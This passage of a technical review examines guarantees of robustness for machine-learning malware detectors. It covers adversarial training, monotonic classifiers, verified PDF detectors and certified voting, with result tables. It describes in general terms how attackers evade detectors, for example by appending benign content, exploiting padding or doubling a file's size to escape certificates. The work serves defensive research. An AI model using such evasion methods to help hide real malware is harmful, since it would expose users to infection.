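Experiments on images confirmed that robustness can fail to carry over to new examples even when the attack stays the same. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained image classifiers on adversarial examples and tested them throughout training. After a certain point, further training kept reducing error under attack on the training images but increased it on the test images, which they called robust overfitting. Stopping training early worked about as well as many of the more elaborate methods proposed since the original form of adversarial training.

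Neither a missing manipulation nor a change in the population explains this result, so a low evasion rate on the training files is weak evidence of robustness on new files, even against the attack used in training. The result comes from past work on images, and malware detectors may overfit more or less. Either way, the defender should attack held-out malware at intervals during training and keep the version that resists best. The finite-list bound then limits how much this selection can make the chosen version's measured robustness exceed its true robustness.

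### What PAD proves

One weakness of adversarial training is that its inner search may miss the worst alteration. PAD tries to make this search tractable. It trains two networks together, a malware detector and an adversary detector that gives high scores to feature vectors that look unlike ordinary files. When the adversary detector's score is above a threshold and the malware detector labels the file benign, PAD returns "not sure" and leaves the file for further analysis.

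During training, the inner search looks for a feature vector x′ that maximises

J(x′) = (the malware detector's loss on x′) − λ · (the adversary detector's score for x′)

The malware detector's loss may have many peaks, and a search that climbs uphill can get stuck on a low one. Li and colleagues design the adversary detector so that its score is convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl. Subtracting a large enough multiple of this score gives J a single peak. The search can also use fractional feature values and ignore dependencies between features, so it covers every attack possible with a real file, as well as some that are not.

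Their first theorem limits how far the search can fall short. Let x be the original vector, x* the best possible alteration and x′ the result after T steps on d features. If J is a single hill in the required sense,

( J(x*) − J(x′) ) / ( J(x*) − J(x) ) ≤ exp( −κT/d )

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the curvature of the two networks. The experiments used 10,000 features, and when Li and colleagues ran this search as an attack, they gave it 100 steps. With these values the right-hand side is at least exp(−0.01), or about 0.99, so the theorem guarantees at most about 1% of the possible improvement. A guarantee of 95% would take about 30,000 steps even if κ were 1. The actual search may do far better than its guarantee.

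The theorem's condition may not hold either. Li and colleagues checked the curvature of J on 100 randomly chosen examples from each of two Android datasets. Most of the values were near zero, and on one dataset, Malscan, some were positive, but the theorem requires all of them to be clearly negative.

The second theorem, on the outer task of adjusting the weights, shows that the average gradient of the worst-case training loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N over N passes through the data, down to a floor set by the error of the inner search. A small gradient means that small adjustments to the weights no longer help much, but the loss can still be high. A detector that misses 40% of the altered training malware could satisfy the theorem.

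Li and colleagues prove that training converges under their conditions. They call this "provable robustness", but neither theorem bounds the evasion rate on the training files, let alone on new ones. Their conclusion lists formal verification of the model's robustness as an open problem.

Their experiments show the difference. For each of three detectors, the table gives the share of altered malware that evaded it when the attacker knew the whole defence. Ordinary adversarial training here means training on a mixture of three gradient attacks. The repeated mixture runs such a mixture five times, each time starting from the previous result. The mimicry attack makes each app resemble 30 benign apps in turn and keeps a version that evades detection.

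| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Ordinary adversarial training | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Repeated mixture | 100% | 30.4% | 11.3% |
| Drebin | Mimicry | 90.0% | 29.4% | 25.7% |
| Malscan | Repeated mixture | 100% | 52.9% | 16.6% |
| Malscan | Mimicry | 93.0% | 47.5% | 46.3% |

PAD resisted the gradient attacks much better than ordinary adversarial training did, but it was only slightly better against mimicry, which needs no gradient. The search that PAD uses in training, when run as an attack, succeeded on 5.5% of the Drebin malware and 2.5% of the Malscan malware, far less often than mimicry did, so it was missing many evasions.

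Training PAD on mimicry for ten more passes reduced mimicry's success on Drebin to 16.4%, but also lowered PAD's accuracy on unaltered files. Before counting any "not sure" results, its false-positive rate was 2.4% on Drebin and 8.6% on Malscan, compared with 0.5% and 2.7% for the undefended network.

### Why training data cannot cover unknown manipulations

Even with exact search and unlimited data, a detector can fail against manipulations that the defender has not listed. Consider two detectors, A and B, that give the same label to every training file and to every version of it that M̂ allows. They differ only on U, a set of files that attackers can produce with an unlisted manipulation, such as encrypting part of the program. A labels these files malicious and B labels them benign. The two detectors have the same training robust risk, so the defender has no basis in the training data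 for choosing A. If attackers can turn any malware file into one in U, B's true robust risk is 100%.

A single weight can make a detector robust on its training files but not on new ones. Suppose a linear detector has a feature that records whether an app contains an encrypted section, but no training file contains one and none of the assumed manipulations adds one. The feature is always 0 in training, so its weight doesn't affect any training score. Weights of +5, 0 and −5 fit the data equally well, but with −5, an attacker could hide almost any malware by adding an encrypted section. A common training penalty on large weights would set the weight to 0, but that value would come from the training method, not from the files.

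Labelling every unfamiliar program malicious would favour A, but it would also mislabel new benign programs, which may use the same encryption tool. To know that A is right, the defender needs information about U that the training set doesn't contain.

Montasser and colleagues turned this kind of argument into a theorem in 2021. They give the learner the full distribution of unaltered files, as if it had infinitely many training examples, and hide only the manipulation set. For some distributions, the learner must still query an attacker at least ½ log₂(K − 1) times, where K is the length of the longest graded series of detectors in the class, each labelling one more example positive than the last. For K = 1,025 this is five queries, and more training files cannot reduce that number.

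### An attacker to learn from

Given the theorem, one possible way to restore a guarantee is to give the learner access to attacks. A perfect attack oracle takes a detector and a labelled file, and either confirms that no allowed change to the file defeats the detector or returns a change that does. Montasser and colleagues describe a simple training method with such an oracle. The learner queries the oracle on each training file and updates the detector whenever the oracle returns a change that defeats it. Training stops when the oracle returns no such change in a full pass through the files.

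How long this takes depends on the Littlestone dimension of the class, the largest number of mistakes that the best possible learner can be forced to make when examples arrive one at a time. Suppose H contains a million detectors and one of them labels every reachable file correctly. The learner can label each file by majority vote among the detectors that have made no mistakes so far. Each mistake by the vote eliminates at least half of the remaining detectors, so the vote makes at most 19 mistakes. After that, the method needs only a moderate number of training files to guarantee a low robust risk on new ones, and the learner never needs a list of the manipulations.

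The list must instead be built into the oracle, so a defender who doesn't know all of M cannot build a perfect one. Montasser and colleagues note that a perfect oracle is generally intractable even for simple manipulation sets. If an ordinary attack program replaces it, they can guarantee a low error only against future attacks by the same program, provided that it doesn't change or adapt.

They also analyse a learner that observes a real attacker. After each successful attack, the learner receives the altered file and its true label and updates the detector. The number of successful attacks is then at most the Littlestone dimension, whatever manipulations the attacker invents and however he adapts. Of the assumptions that restore a guarantee, this is probably the closest to how antivirus companies work, since they collect malware that their products missed and send out updates.

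The theory still fits malware detection only loosely. It assumes that someone discovers each miss, and one evasive file may infect thousands of machines before anyone does. It also assumes that the class contains a detector that correctly classifies everything attackers can produce. The bound is only useful for a small class. For a network with about two million 32-bit weights, the same halving argument gives a bound of about 65 million successful attacks.

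### Features that vary little

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) instead make an assumption about the detector's features. The defender trains on a source set S of changes, while the attacker can use a larger target set T. The gap between the training risk under S and the true risk under T is the sum of a sampling gap and a gap due to the extra changes in T. These correspond to two of the four errors that separate a measured evasion rate from the risk in use.

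To bound the second gap, they treat a detector as a feature extractor followed by a final classifier. The variation of the features across T is the average, over files, of the greatest distance between the features of any two versions of the same file. If the final classifier's output changes by at most σ per unit of feature distance, and the loss changes by at most ρ per unit of output, then

(risk under T) − (risk under S) ≤ ρ · σ · (variation across T)

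For example, if ρ = 1, σ = 2 and the variation is 0.05, the unknown changes can raise the average loss by at most 0.1. This is because no change in T can move a file's features far enough to change its loss by much.

A defender cannot calculate how much features vary across an unknown T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that features which vary little across S also vary little across T, to a known degree. They train networks to reduce variation across S and report better resistance to unforeseen attacks on several image datasets.

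Malware seems likely to break this assumption. If S contains only added code, a detector could ignore added code and have no variation across S, but encrypting the malicious part of the program might still change all its features. The assumption is more plausible when the new changes closely resemble the old ones, but even then it can be wrong. The detectors that McFadden and colleagues hardened missed most malware once the attacker had new snippets of benign code. Those detectors weren't trained to reduce variation, so the experiment doesn't directly test Dai and colleagues' method.

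### Permission to abstain

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the detector decline to label some files. The learner receives labelled training files from a population P and a batch of unlabelled test files. An attacker may have chosen the test files without any restriction, so the theorem has no manipulation set. The learner returns a detector that makes few errors on the test files it labels and rarely declines to label a file from P.

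The method addresses the problem of detectors A and B. It searches the class for detectors that agree with the chosen one on almost all the training files but disagree with it on many of the test files. The training data gives little information about how to label the test files on which they disagree, so the method abstains on those files.

A malware defender can meet some of the conditions. Antivirus companies receive unlabelled files in large batches, and they can quarantine a doubtful file or send it to an analyst. Montasser and colleagues point out that the detector may abstain on most of the test files if most are adversarial. This might be acceptable for an email gateway that can hold attachments for an hour, but an attacker could also flood the analysts with odd files. A product on a laptop has to decide about a single program immediately and can't wait for a batch.

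The theorem also requires some detector in the class to label both the training and the test files correctly, and it limits abstentions only on files that resemble the training population. If a new version of a popular program is built with an unfamiliar tool, the detector may abstain on it for every customer who installs it.

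## Detectors whose design proves resistance to certain changes

A defender can design a detector so that certain changes never help an attacker, no matter how many he makes or how well he searches for an evasion. The best-studied way is to make the classifier monotonic, so that raising a feature's value never lowers the maliciousness score.

### Why added content cannot hide malware from a monotonic classifier

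Write x ≤ x′ when no feature has a lower value in x′ than in x. The guarantee needs two conditions:

1. Every permitted change keeps each feature the same or raises it, so φ(z) ≤ φ(z′) for every z′ in M̂(z).
2. The classifier is monotonic, so c(x) ≤ c(x′) whenever x ≤ x′.

Together they give

f(z) = c(φ(z)) ≤ c(φ(z′)) = f(z′)

If f(z) ≥ τ, then f(z′) ≥ τ. A detector that flags the original file therefore flags every altered version, however many changes the attacker made. The proof doesn't depend on a particular population of files, so it also covers new malware as long as the first condition still holds.

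An Android detector might score apps on three features. Sending text messages has weight 2, reading contacts has weight 1, and containing a certain advertising library has weight −1.5, because the library is common in benign apps. The detector flags any app that scores at least 2. Malware with the first two features scores 3. If the attacker adds the library, the score falls to 1.5 and the detector labels the app benign. Changing the library's weight to 0 makes the classifier monotonic, meaning that adding features can never lower an app's score. The malware then scores 3 with or without the library.

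The attacker can still replace the usual function for sending messages with an equivalent that the detector has no feature for. The first feature then drops from 1 to 0, the score falls to 1, and the detector misses the malware. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the replacement violates the first condition.

The new weight also causes a false alarm on a benign messaging app that sends texts, reads contacts and contains the library. The app used to score 1.5 and now scores 3. No choice of weights can separate this app from the altered malware, because both have the same three features and any detector that uses only these features must give them the same label. The defender has to find more features or accept either false alarms or missed malware.

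Monotonicity also makes robust risk easy to measure. If the detector flags the original, no permitted change helps, so an attacker succeeds only with malware that the detector already misses:

R(P, M̂) = P over z drawn from P [ f(z) < τ ]

The right-hand side is the ordinary miss rate. The defender can estimate it from unaltered files held out of training, without running any attack, so the estimate has sampling error but no search error. The false-positive rate still matters, because a detector that flags every file is also monotonic.

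### What monotonic detectors miss

Incer and colleagues (2018) accepted a substantially lower detection rate in exchange for this guarantee. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that their monotonic detector caught 62% of malware in a test that respected the order in which files appeared, using a dataset of more than 1.1 million programs. Monotonicity had lowered the detection rate by about 13%. The robust risk against added content was therefore about 38%, and attackers could have used the missed malware without altering it.

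In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) made two Windows malware detectors monotonic by forbidding negative weights. One was MalConv, and the other was a linear classifier that looks for particular six-byte sequences. They trained on two million files and tested on 80,000. With the restriction, the share of malware caught fell from 97.2% to 88.8% for MalConv and from 98.7% to 88.5% for the linear classifier.

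Fleshman and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, but judging by their accuracy, precision and recall, all four detectors flagged roughly 7% to 10% of benign files as malware, which is far too many for a product.

The attacks appended an unused section to each malware file. Adding the 41 most benign-looking byte sequences got every file past the ordinary linear classifier and none past the monotonic one. In a test on 1,000 files, 95.4% evaded ordinary MalConv. The attack failed on the rest only because rounding had fixed their scores at exactly 1, which left no gradient to follow.

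The monotonic MalConv should have had an evasion rate of zero, but 0.6% of the files evaded detection. MalConv fills the unused part of its input with a special padding value, and the network had learned to treat padding as slightly malicious, probably because malware in the training data was shorter than benign software. Appending bytes replaced some of the padding and so removed evidence of malice. Random bytes worked as well as bytes chosen by the attack. The classifier was monotonic, but appending bytes, which seems only to add to the file, lowered one of the classifier's inputs and so violated the first condition. Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing this by making the network ignore padding.

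The paper also suggests using the ordinary model most of the time and switching to the monotonic one when there are signs of an attack. But the two models together are not monotonic, so the proof would not cover an attacker who evades the ordinary model without triggering the switch.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, give the most recent comparison of trade-offs. They used 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, trained each detector on apps from 2021, and updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps. The test period ran from July 2022 to December 2024. Attackers could insert up to 100 pieces of benign code into each app.

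Their own detector, MalSets, is monotonic even though most of its network is unrestricted. It works in three steps:

1. A general-purpose text encoder and a small network turn each feature of the app, such as the name of a permission, into 200 numbers.
2. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the highest number that any feature produced.
3. It adds up these maxima with non-negative weights.

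Adding a feature cannot lower a maximum, so it cannot lower the score. The encoder also accepts feature names that were absent from the training year, which made up 85% of the distinct names in the test period.

The table compares ordinary and monotonic versions of six detectors. The first two rows, from Fleshman and colleagues, give the share of malware caught. The other rows, from Herzog and colleagues, give F1 scores, with evasion rates under the greedy APG attack.

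| Detector | Ordinary version, unaltered files | Monotonic version, unaltered files | Ordinary version, evasion rate | Monotonic version, evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 97.2% caught | 88.8% caught | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Six-byte sequences | 98.7% caught | 88.5% caught | 100% | 0% |
| Drebin | F1 30.5% | F1 23.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | F1 38.1% | F1 23.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network on Drebin features | F1 37.5% | F1 13.1% | 100% | 0% |
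| MalSets | F1 48.1% | F1 38.4% | 96.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the proof, so measuring them mainly checks that the researchers implemented the detectors correctly. The main findings are the losses on unaltered files, which vary widely. MalSets lost about a fifth of its F1 score, while the neural network on Drebin features lost about two thirds.

Restricting only part of a network can reduce detection performance without preventing evasion. Herzog and colleagues tried non-negative weights in just the last layer of the Drebin network. Earlier layers could still lower the inputs to that layer, so APG evaded the detector every time. The F1 score also fell from 37.5% to 17.5%.

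A monotonic detector that flags a piece of malware must also flag any benign app that has all of the malware's features. Better features can make this problem less common, as the messaging app example suggests. Herzog and colleagues found that it affected 32% of malware when detectors used 10,000 selected features, but only 3% when they used every feature name in the app.

Whether the guarantee is worthwhile also depends on how often attackers add content. In another test, the attacker altered every malware app with APG, and the altered apps entered the monthly updates with correct labels. The F1 score of the unrestricted version of MalSets fell from 48.1% to 36.7%, and to 30.3% when the attacker also lowered scores enough to keep the altered apps from being chosen for labelling. The monotonic version stayed at 38.4%. Monotonicity may therefore help a defender who can label altered malware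 every month only if attackers alter most of their malware. Without monotonicity, a defender who cannot do this labelling would detect almost no malware altered with APG.

None of these experiments tested the equivalent-function attack from the worked example. Herzog and colleagues leave out removal and obfuscation, and they consider it an open problem how to remove malicious features without breaking the malware. Fleshman and colleagues leave out packing, which compresses or encrypts a program so that its original bytes no longer appear in the file.

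### Verified PDF detectors

Chen, Wang and colleagues also proved resistance to some removals, for a detector of malicious PDFs. A PDF is a tree of objects, with subtrees under the root for things such as the pages, the metadata and actions to run when the file opens. The detector is a neural network with 3,514 features, each recording whether a certain path occurs in the tree.

They measure a change by the number of subtrees directly under the root that it affects, regardless of their size. Inserting a thousand harmless pages counts as one change because all the pages belong to one subtree. This measure suits malware better than counting altered features, since an insertion among the pages can switch on any of 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations of 1,195 features.

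Chen and colleagues cover all the allowed changes at once by calculating with ranges instead of single values. Suppose the attacker cannot change x₁ = 1 but can set x₂ to 0 or 1. A unit that computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) then has a value between 1 and 2. If the score is three times this value minus 1, it lies between 2 and 5. With a threshold of 1.5, the label stays malicious whatever the attacker does to x₂. The same arithmetic works through a whole network, but the calculated ranges can become wider than the true ones, so some robust files get no certificate.

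During training, they add the worst loss within these ranges to the ordinary loss. The result is a network for which the ranges stay narrow and most malware gets a certificate. They trained seven such networks for different combinations of five kinds of change:

- deleting any part of one subtree, or of two;
- inserting anything in one subtree, in 41 of the 42 possible subtrees, or in all 42.

The data came from the Contagio collection, with about 13,000 PDFs for training and 6,000 for testing. The best-balanced network was trained to resist insertions in one subtree and deletions in one subtree. Its certified accuracy on 3,416 malicious test files, averaged over three kinds of change, was 92.27%. It flagged 0.56% of the 2,698 benign test files (about 15), compared with 0.07% (about 2) for an ordinary network. Training to resist insertions in all 42 subtrees raised the false-positive rate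 to 1.93%, close to that of monotonic classifiers on the same data.

Each certificate covers one test file and one kind of change, such as any deletion within one subtree. It does not cover an attacker who deletes part of one subtree and inserts something into another, even though the proof would cover each change alone.

Chen and colleagues tested their networks against several attackers who ignored these limits. Under two attacks with full knowledge of the model, the best-balanced network's accuracy was 7% higher than that of any of the twelve undefended or differently defended models in the comparison. Another attack mutates PDFs at random, keeps the promising ones and runs them in a sandbox to check that they still do harm. It needed up to 21 times as many edits to evade the verified network, and a version adapted to the defence needed up to 3.7 times as many. The certificates therefore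 made evasion harder through changes they do not cover, but did not prevent it. The sandbox ran an old version of Adobe Reader on Windows XP, so these figures are weak evidence about current PDF malware.

One of the twelve comparison models simply examines each subtree separately and flags the PDF if any of them looks malicious. Inserting new subtrees cannot remove the one that raised the alarm. On this dataset, the model had the same 0.07% false-positive rate as the ordinary network, so the guarantee added no false alarms. Like MalSets, it relies on the most suspicious evidence and doesn't let benign evidence cancel it. But it was among the models that did worse than the verified network under attacks with full knowledge.

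### Properties that hold for every input

A certificate for each test file has a practical drawback. When a detector is in use, it sees only the altered file, and the defender can't check whether the unknown original had a certificate. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, instead proved statements about every possible feature vector. They studied five properties:

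- Monotonicity: raising a chosen feature never lowers the score. For some features they required the reverse.
- Stability: changing a chosen feature to any value moves the score by at most a fixed amount.
- High confidence: if the classifier is at least 98% sure that an input is malicious, changing cheap features cannot make the label benign.
- Redundancy: to reverse such a confident label, the attacker must change at least one feature in each of several groups of cheap features.
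- Small neighbourhood: small changes to all the features move the score by only a small amount.

None of these properties forces the detector to flag every input through a chain of neighbouring inputs. Stability and small neighbourhood limit changes in the score but allow the label to change near the threshold. The high-confidence property requires the altered input to be labelled malicious, but not with 98% confidence, so the requirement need not extend to that input's own neighbours.

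Chen and colleagues train a classifier made of rules, each of which adds a weight to the score when its conditions hold. Their example is a detector for websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such sites often run several background tasks at once, so more tasks should never make a site look safer. A solver searches for two sites that break this requirement and finds that the classifier rates a site with one task as more suspicious than an otherwise identical site with three. The training program adds a constraint that rules out this pair, adjusts the weights, and calls the solver again. Once the solver proves that no such pair exists, the classifier meets the requirement for all inputs.

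The three datasets covered mining websites, spam accounts on Twitter and spam links on Twitter, and none contained malware files. For spam accounts, a classifier with all five properties caught 81.6% of spammers with 2.4% false positives, compared with 87.0% and 2.3% for an ordinary tree ensemble. For mining sites, both classifiers caught every malicious site in the test set, but enforcing the properties raised the false positive rate from 0.3% to 3.2%. On the largest dataset, training with the properties took a median of three days, compared with about a minute for an ordinary model.

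Monotonicity reduced performance much less in detecting spam links than in detecting malware. Monotonic tree ensembles caught 99.4% of spam links with 1.7% false positives, while ordinary ones caught 99.0% with 1.5%. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues made only 7 of the 25 features monotonic, and chose them because higher values were associated with spam. The malware detectors discussed above could not use any of their features as evidence that a program was benign.

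These experiments verified properties but did not measure whether attackers could evade detection by building new spam accounts. They show that training a classifier for one property does not ensure that it has the others. The spam-account classifier trained only for monotonicity violated all four other properties. Networks trained on adversarial examples to have the properties almost always violated them on at least one input.

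The proofs also depend on a judgement about which features are cheap for an attacker to change. To support it, Chen and colleagues studied 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost about $1,600 on average, and those with longer names about $300, so they treated longer names as cheap to change but not very short ones. A malware defender using these properties would need similar evidence about what it costs an attacker to remove a system call or disguise an import.

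### Can every robust detector be made monotonic?

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) start with features whose values an attacker cannot easily lower. They chose 40 by hand for Windows programs, including the number of sections in the file, the number of imported functions, and signs that someone has removed a digital signature. A monotonic classifier that uses these features has the guarantee proved above.

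The guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code. That assumption is reasonable for criminals who rent finished malware, but the malware's author can rewrite it to import fewer functions. The guarantee also prevents the detector from using many popular features, such as the share of a file's bytes that are zero, which falls when someone adds nonzero bytes.

Gimenez and colleagues also state a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on suitably processed features. Their proof has a gap. They define a detector as robust if no permitted change turns a malicious label benign, but in the proof they assume that no permitted change lowers the score. With a threshold of 0.5, a change that lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the label malicious, so a detector can be robust even if its score falls.

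The argument does work for the label, written as 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. If a detector is robust, no permitted change turns a 1 into a 0. We can therefore use the label as a single new feature, and a classifier that returns this feature is monotonic. This result is nearly trivial, because computing the feature requires the robust detector we were hoping to build. Herzog and colleagues cite the theorem as showing that a monotonic score is necessary for robustness against additions, but monotonicity is only sufficient.

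The theorem nevertheless suggests the practical idea of learning features that attackers can't lower. Gimenez and colleagues do this with ERDALT, a network whose first layer forms weighted sums of the original features and whose remaining layers are monotonic. Suppose an attacker replaces a call to the Windows function CreateFile with one to CreateFileEx. One count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1. A feature that adds the two counts does not change, so a monotonic classifier can safely use it. The same approach would repair the worked example if the defender knew about the equivalent function for sending messages.

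They prove that ERDALT is robust if there are finitely many possible changes to the feature vector and the defender knows them all. Call these changes δ₁, δ₂ and so on, and let L be the first layer. Training aims for L(δ) ≥ 0 for each of them. If an attacker makes a series of changes, then because L is linear,

L(φ(z′)) − L(φ(z)) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … ≥ 0

The inputs to the monotonic layers never fall, so neither does the score.

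Both assumptions are hard to meet. Adding the same section to a small file and a large one changes the share of each byte value by different amounts, so a short list of changes may not cover features based on these shares. The defender also learns the list from attack examples, which can't include a manipulation that nobody has recorded. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT only empirically robust. Even for known changes, the condition needs checking after training, because the training loss penalises negative values of L(δ) but doesn't rule them out.

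The training data were 12,000 malware files from 120 families and 12,000 benign files, and the test malware came from 550 other families. Each of 200 correctly detected malware files underwent eight attacks, with a limit of one minute per attack, and counted as evasive if any attack succeeded. The measure of ordinary performance was AUC, the chance that a random malware file scores higher than a random benign one, which is 50% for guessing. EMBER is a standard set of several thousand features.

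| Classifier | AUC, 40 features | Evasion rate, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Evasion rate, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 0% | 91.6% | 18.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 0% | 87.4% | 28.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 1.0% | 97.5% | 25.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 0% | 92.7% | 26.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 1.5% | 96.2% | 19.0% |

On the EMBER features, which attackers can lower as well as raise, monotonic classifiers were no harder to evade than ordinary ones. On the 40 chosen features, nearly all the attacks failed even without a monotonic classifier. The ordinary neural network had no evasions and a far higher AUC than the monotonic one. With 200 files, that result only shows that the evasion rate for these eight attacks is below about 1.5%, while the monotonic network has a proof that covers all permitted changes. But the monotonic network's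 AUC of 69% is so poor that few defenders would accept it in exchange for the proof.

Gimenez and colleagues gave the defences that learn from attacks 1,033 adversarial examples. On EMBER features, ERDALT had an AUC of 93.0% and an evasion rate of 4.0%. Adversarial training had an evasion rate of about 5% and, with a random forest, an AUC of 97.6%. A cruder method did better than ERDALT on both measures, with an AUC of 95.2% and no evasions. It discarded every feature whose value had decreased in any of the recorded attacks and trained an ordinary random forest on the rest. The forest is not monotonic, so no proof covers it, and the test attacks appear to come from the same software package as those in the training examples. An attacker who could lower one of the remaining features might evade detection much more often.

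## Certificates obtained by voting over altered files or training sets

The restriction that gives a monotonic detector its guarantee also makes it less accurate, because the detector cannot use evidence that a program is benign. Voting can produce a certificate without this restriction. The defender runs a classifier on many pieces of a file, or on many altered copies of it, and labels the file by majority vote. If a change to the file can affect only some of the votes, a large enough majority guarantees that the label stays the same. Researchers developed these methods for images and have since adapted several of them to malware. The same reasoning works against poisoning when the votes come from classifiers trained on different files.

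### Votes by windows of a file

*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides a program into consecutive windows of equal size. A version of MalConv labels each window separately, and the program receives the most common label.

Take a file of 2,000,000 bytes in 100 windows of 20,000 bytes, and suppose that 70 windows vote malicious and 30 vote benign. An attacker who turns k malicious votes leaves 70 − k against 30 + k, so the malicious side keeps its majority if k is at most 19. A run of p overwritten bytes touches at most

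Δ = ⌈p / 20,000⌉ + 1

windows, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and the extra 1 allows for a run that starts partway through a window. For p = 360,000 this gives 18 + 1 = 19, so no contiguous overwrite of up to 360,000 bytes can change the label. DRSM counts a tie as malicious, which raises the limits to 20 votes and 380,000 bytes.

In general, with n_m malicious and n_b benign votes, the malicious label is certified when n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ. The factor is 2 because each changed vote lowers n_m by one and raises n_b by one. The proof assumes that the attacker changes the vote of every window they alter, so the certificate holds even if they know the whole model and choose the best possible bytes.

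The certificate applies only if the overwritten bytes are contiguous, though. In the example, it does not cover an attacker who alters just 21 bytes, one in each of 21 malicious windows.

Saha and colleagues used programs collected in 2022 to test versions that divide a fixed two-megabyte input into 4 to 24 windows. The table gives certified accuracy for a change that touches two windows, and the last column gives the longest overwrite the certificate covers.

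| Windows | Accuracy on unaltered files | Certified accuracy | Overwrite covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 12.2% | 512 KB |
| 8 | 97.8% | 40.9% | 256 KB |
| 12 | 95.9% | 46.2% | 171 KB |
| 16 | 93.3% | 49.2% | 128 KB |
| 20 | 91.2% | 52.7% | 102 KB |
| 24 | 90.2% | 54.0% | 85 KB |

Certified accuracy rises partly because the certificates cover smaller changes. Ordinary accuracy falls at the same time because a smaller window is less likely to contain enough evidence of malice. Saha and colleagues report certified accuracy of 37% to 64% for a change of 200 KB, but no version in their table exceeds 54%, even for smaller changes.

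File size probably explains much of the low certified accuracy. DRSM ignores windows that contain only padding, so short files get fewer votes. To be certified against changes to two windows, malware needs a lead of at least four votes, and a benign file needs at least five. With eight windows of 256 KB, a file shorter than 768 KB occupies at most three windows, so it cannot be certified even if every vote is correct. A file that occupies four windows can be certified only if it is malware and the vote is unanimous.

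In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) use much smaller windows, of 512 to 4,096 bytes. They extend a 2023 workshop paper in which Gibert, Zizzo and Le covered overwritten and appended bytes. For the 2024 paper, they trained on older Windows programs and tested on the most recent ones, all no larger than one megabyte.

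MalConv with 512-byte windows classified 96.1% of unaltered files correctly. Certified accuracy was 93.5% when an attacker could overwrite 10% of the file, 80.5% at 30% and 62.5% at 40%. It was zero at 50%, because an attacker who controls half the windows can outvote the rest.

These figures look far better than DRSM's partly because Gibert and colleagues measure the change as a share of each file. Ten per cent of a 100 KB program is 10 KB, whereas DRSM's certificates cover at least 85 KB. The small windows also help, because a 100 KB program fills about 200 of them and the winning class can lead by many votes.

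### Inserted bytes

If an attacker inserts one byte at the start of the 2,000,000-byte file, every later byte shifts by one position, so each of the 100 windows loses its last byte and gains a new first byte. Most votes would probably stay the same, but the proof no longer applies because it requires that at most 19 or 20 windows change. Saha and colleagues include insertions among the attacks they aim to resist, but their bound holds only for changes that leave the other windows in place, such as overwriting or appending bytes.

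Gibert and colleagues deal with this by padding the file before they cut it. A Windows program consists of headers followed by sections that hold its code and data. They add zeros to the headers and to each section until each fills a whole number of windows. An attacker who inserts a new section then fills new windows, and the later sections still start at the beginning of a window. He adds votes without turning the old ones, so the certificate needs only half the lead:

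n_m ≥ n_b + Δ

The lead this formula requires is slightly too small. Suppose a program consists of one section that fills one and a half windows, and both windows vote malicious, giving a lead of two. If the attacker extends the section by one window's length, Δ is 1 + 1 = 2, so the program receives a certificate. But the new bytes replace the padding in the second window, which may flip its vote, and also create a third window, so the vote can become two to one for benign. Requiring a lead of Δ + 1 repairs the proof and would hardly affect the results for programs with hundreds of windows.

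The proof also assumes that the padding step finds the same section boundaries before and after the attack, but that step reads the boundaries from the file's headers, which the attacker can partly rewrite.

Certified accuracy against insertions was 94.9% when the payload was 10% of the file's size, 85.6% at 50% and 43.1% at 90%. At 100% it was zero, since the added windows could supply as many votes as the original ones. An attacker can therefore avoid every certificate by doubling the file's size, which is often easy. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and they found that detection fell considerably when they injected that much benign code. A monotonic detector's guarantee has no such limit on added content.

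They also ran five attacks on 500 malware files and computed how many of the files had a certificate covering each attack. The table gives their results for MalConv with 512-byte windows.

| Attack | Ordinary MalConv, detected | Voting, detected | Voting, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bytes at the end and in unused gaps | 85.0% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| 4,096 bytes after the headers | 35.6% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
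| Ten benign sections (GAMMA) | 26.2% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Extended gaps between sections | 22.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| All of these combined | 33.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

The last two columns give both a lower and an upper bound on the robust risk, whereas an attack alone gives only a lower bound. The combined attack left 14.8% of the files undetected, including 3.2% that the detector missed before any attack. The certificates rule out evasion for 81.6%. So between 14.8% and 18.4% of these files have a version that evades the detector under the combined manipulations. A better search over the same manipulations could raise the measured rate by at most 3.6 points, but a wider set of manipulations could raise it much further.

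The guarantee also depends on the classifier. When Gibert and colleagues used a different network with 2,048-byte windows, it detected 83.0% of the malware under the combined attack but certified only 69.6%, which leaves far more room for a better attack to succeed.

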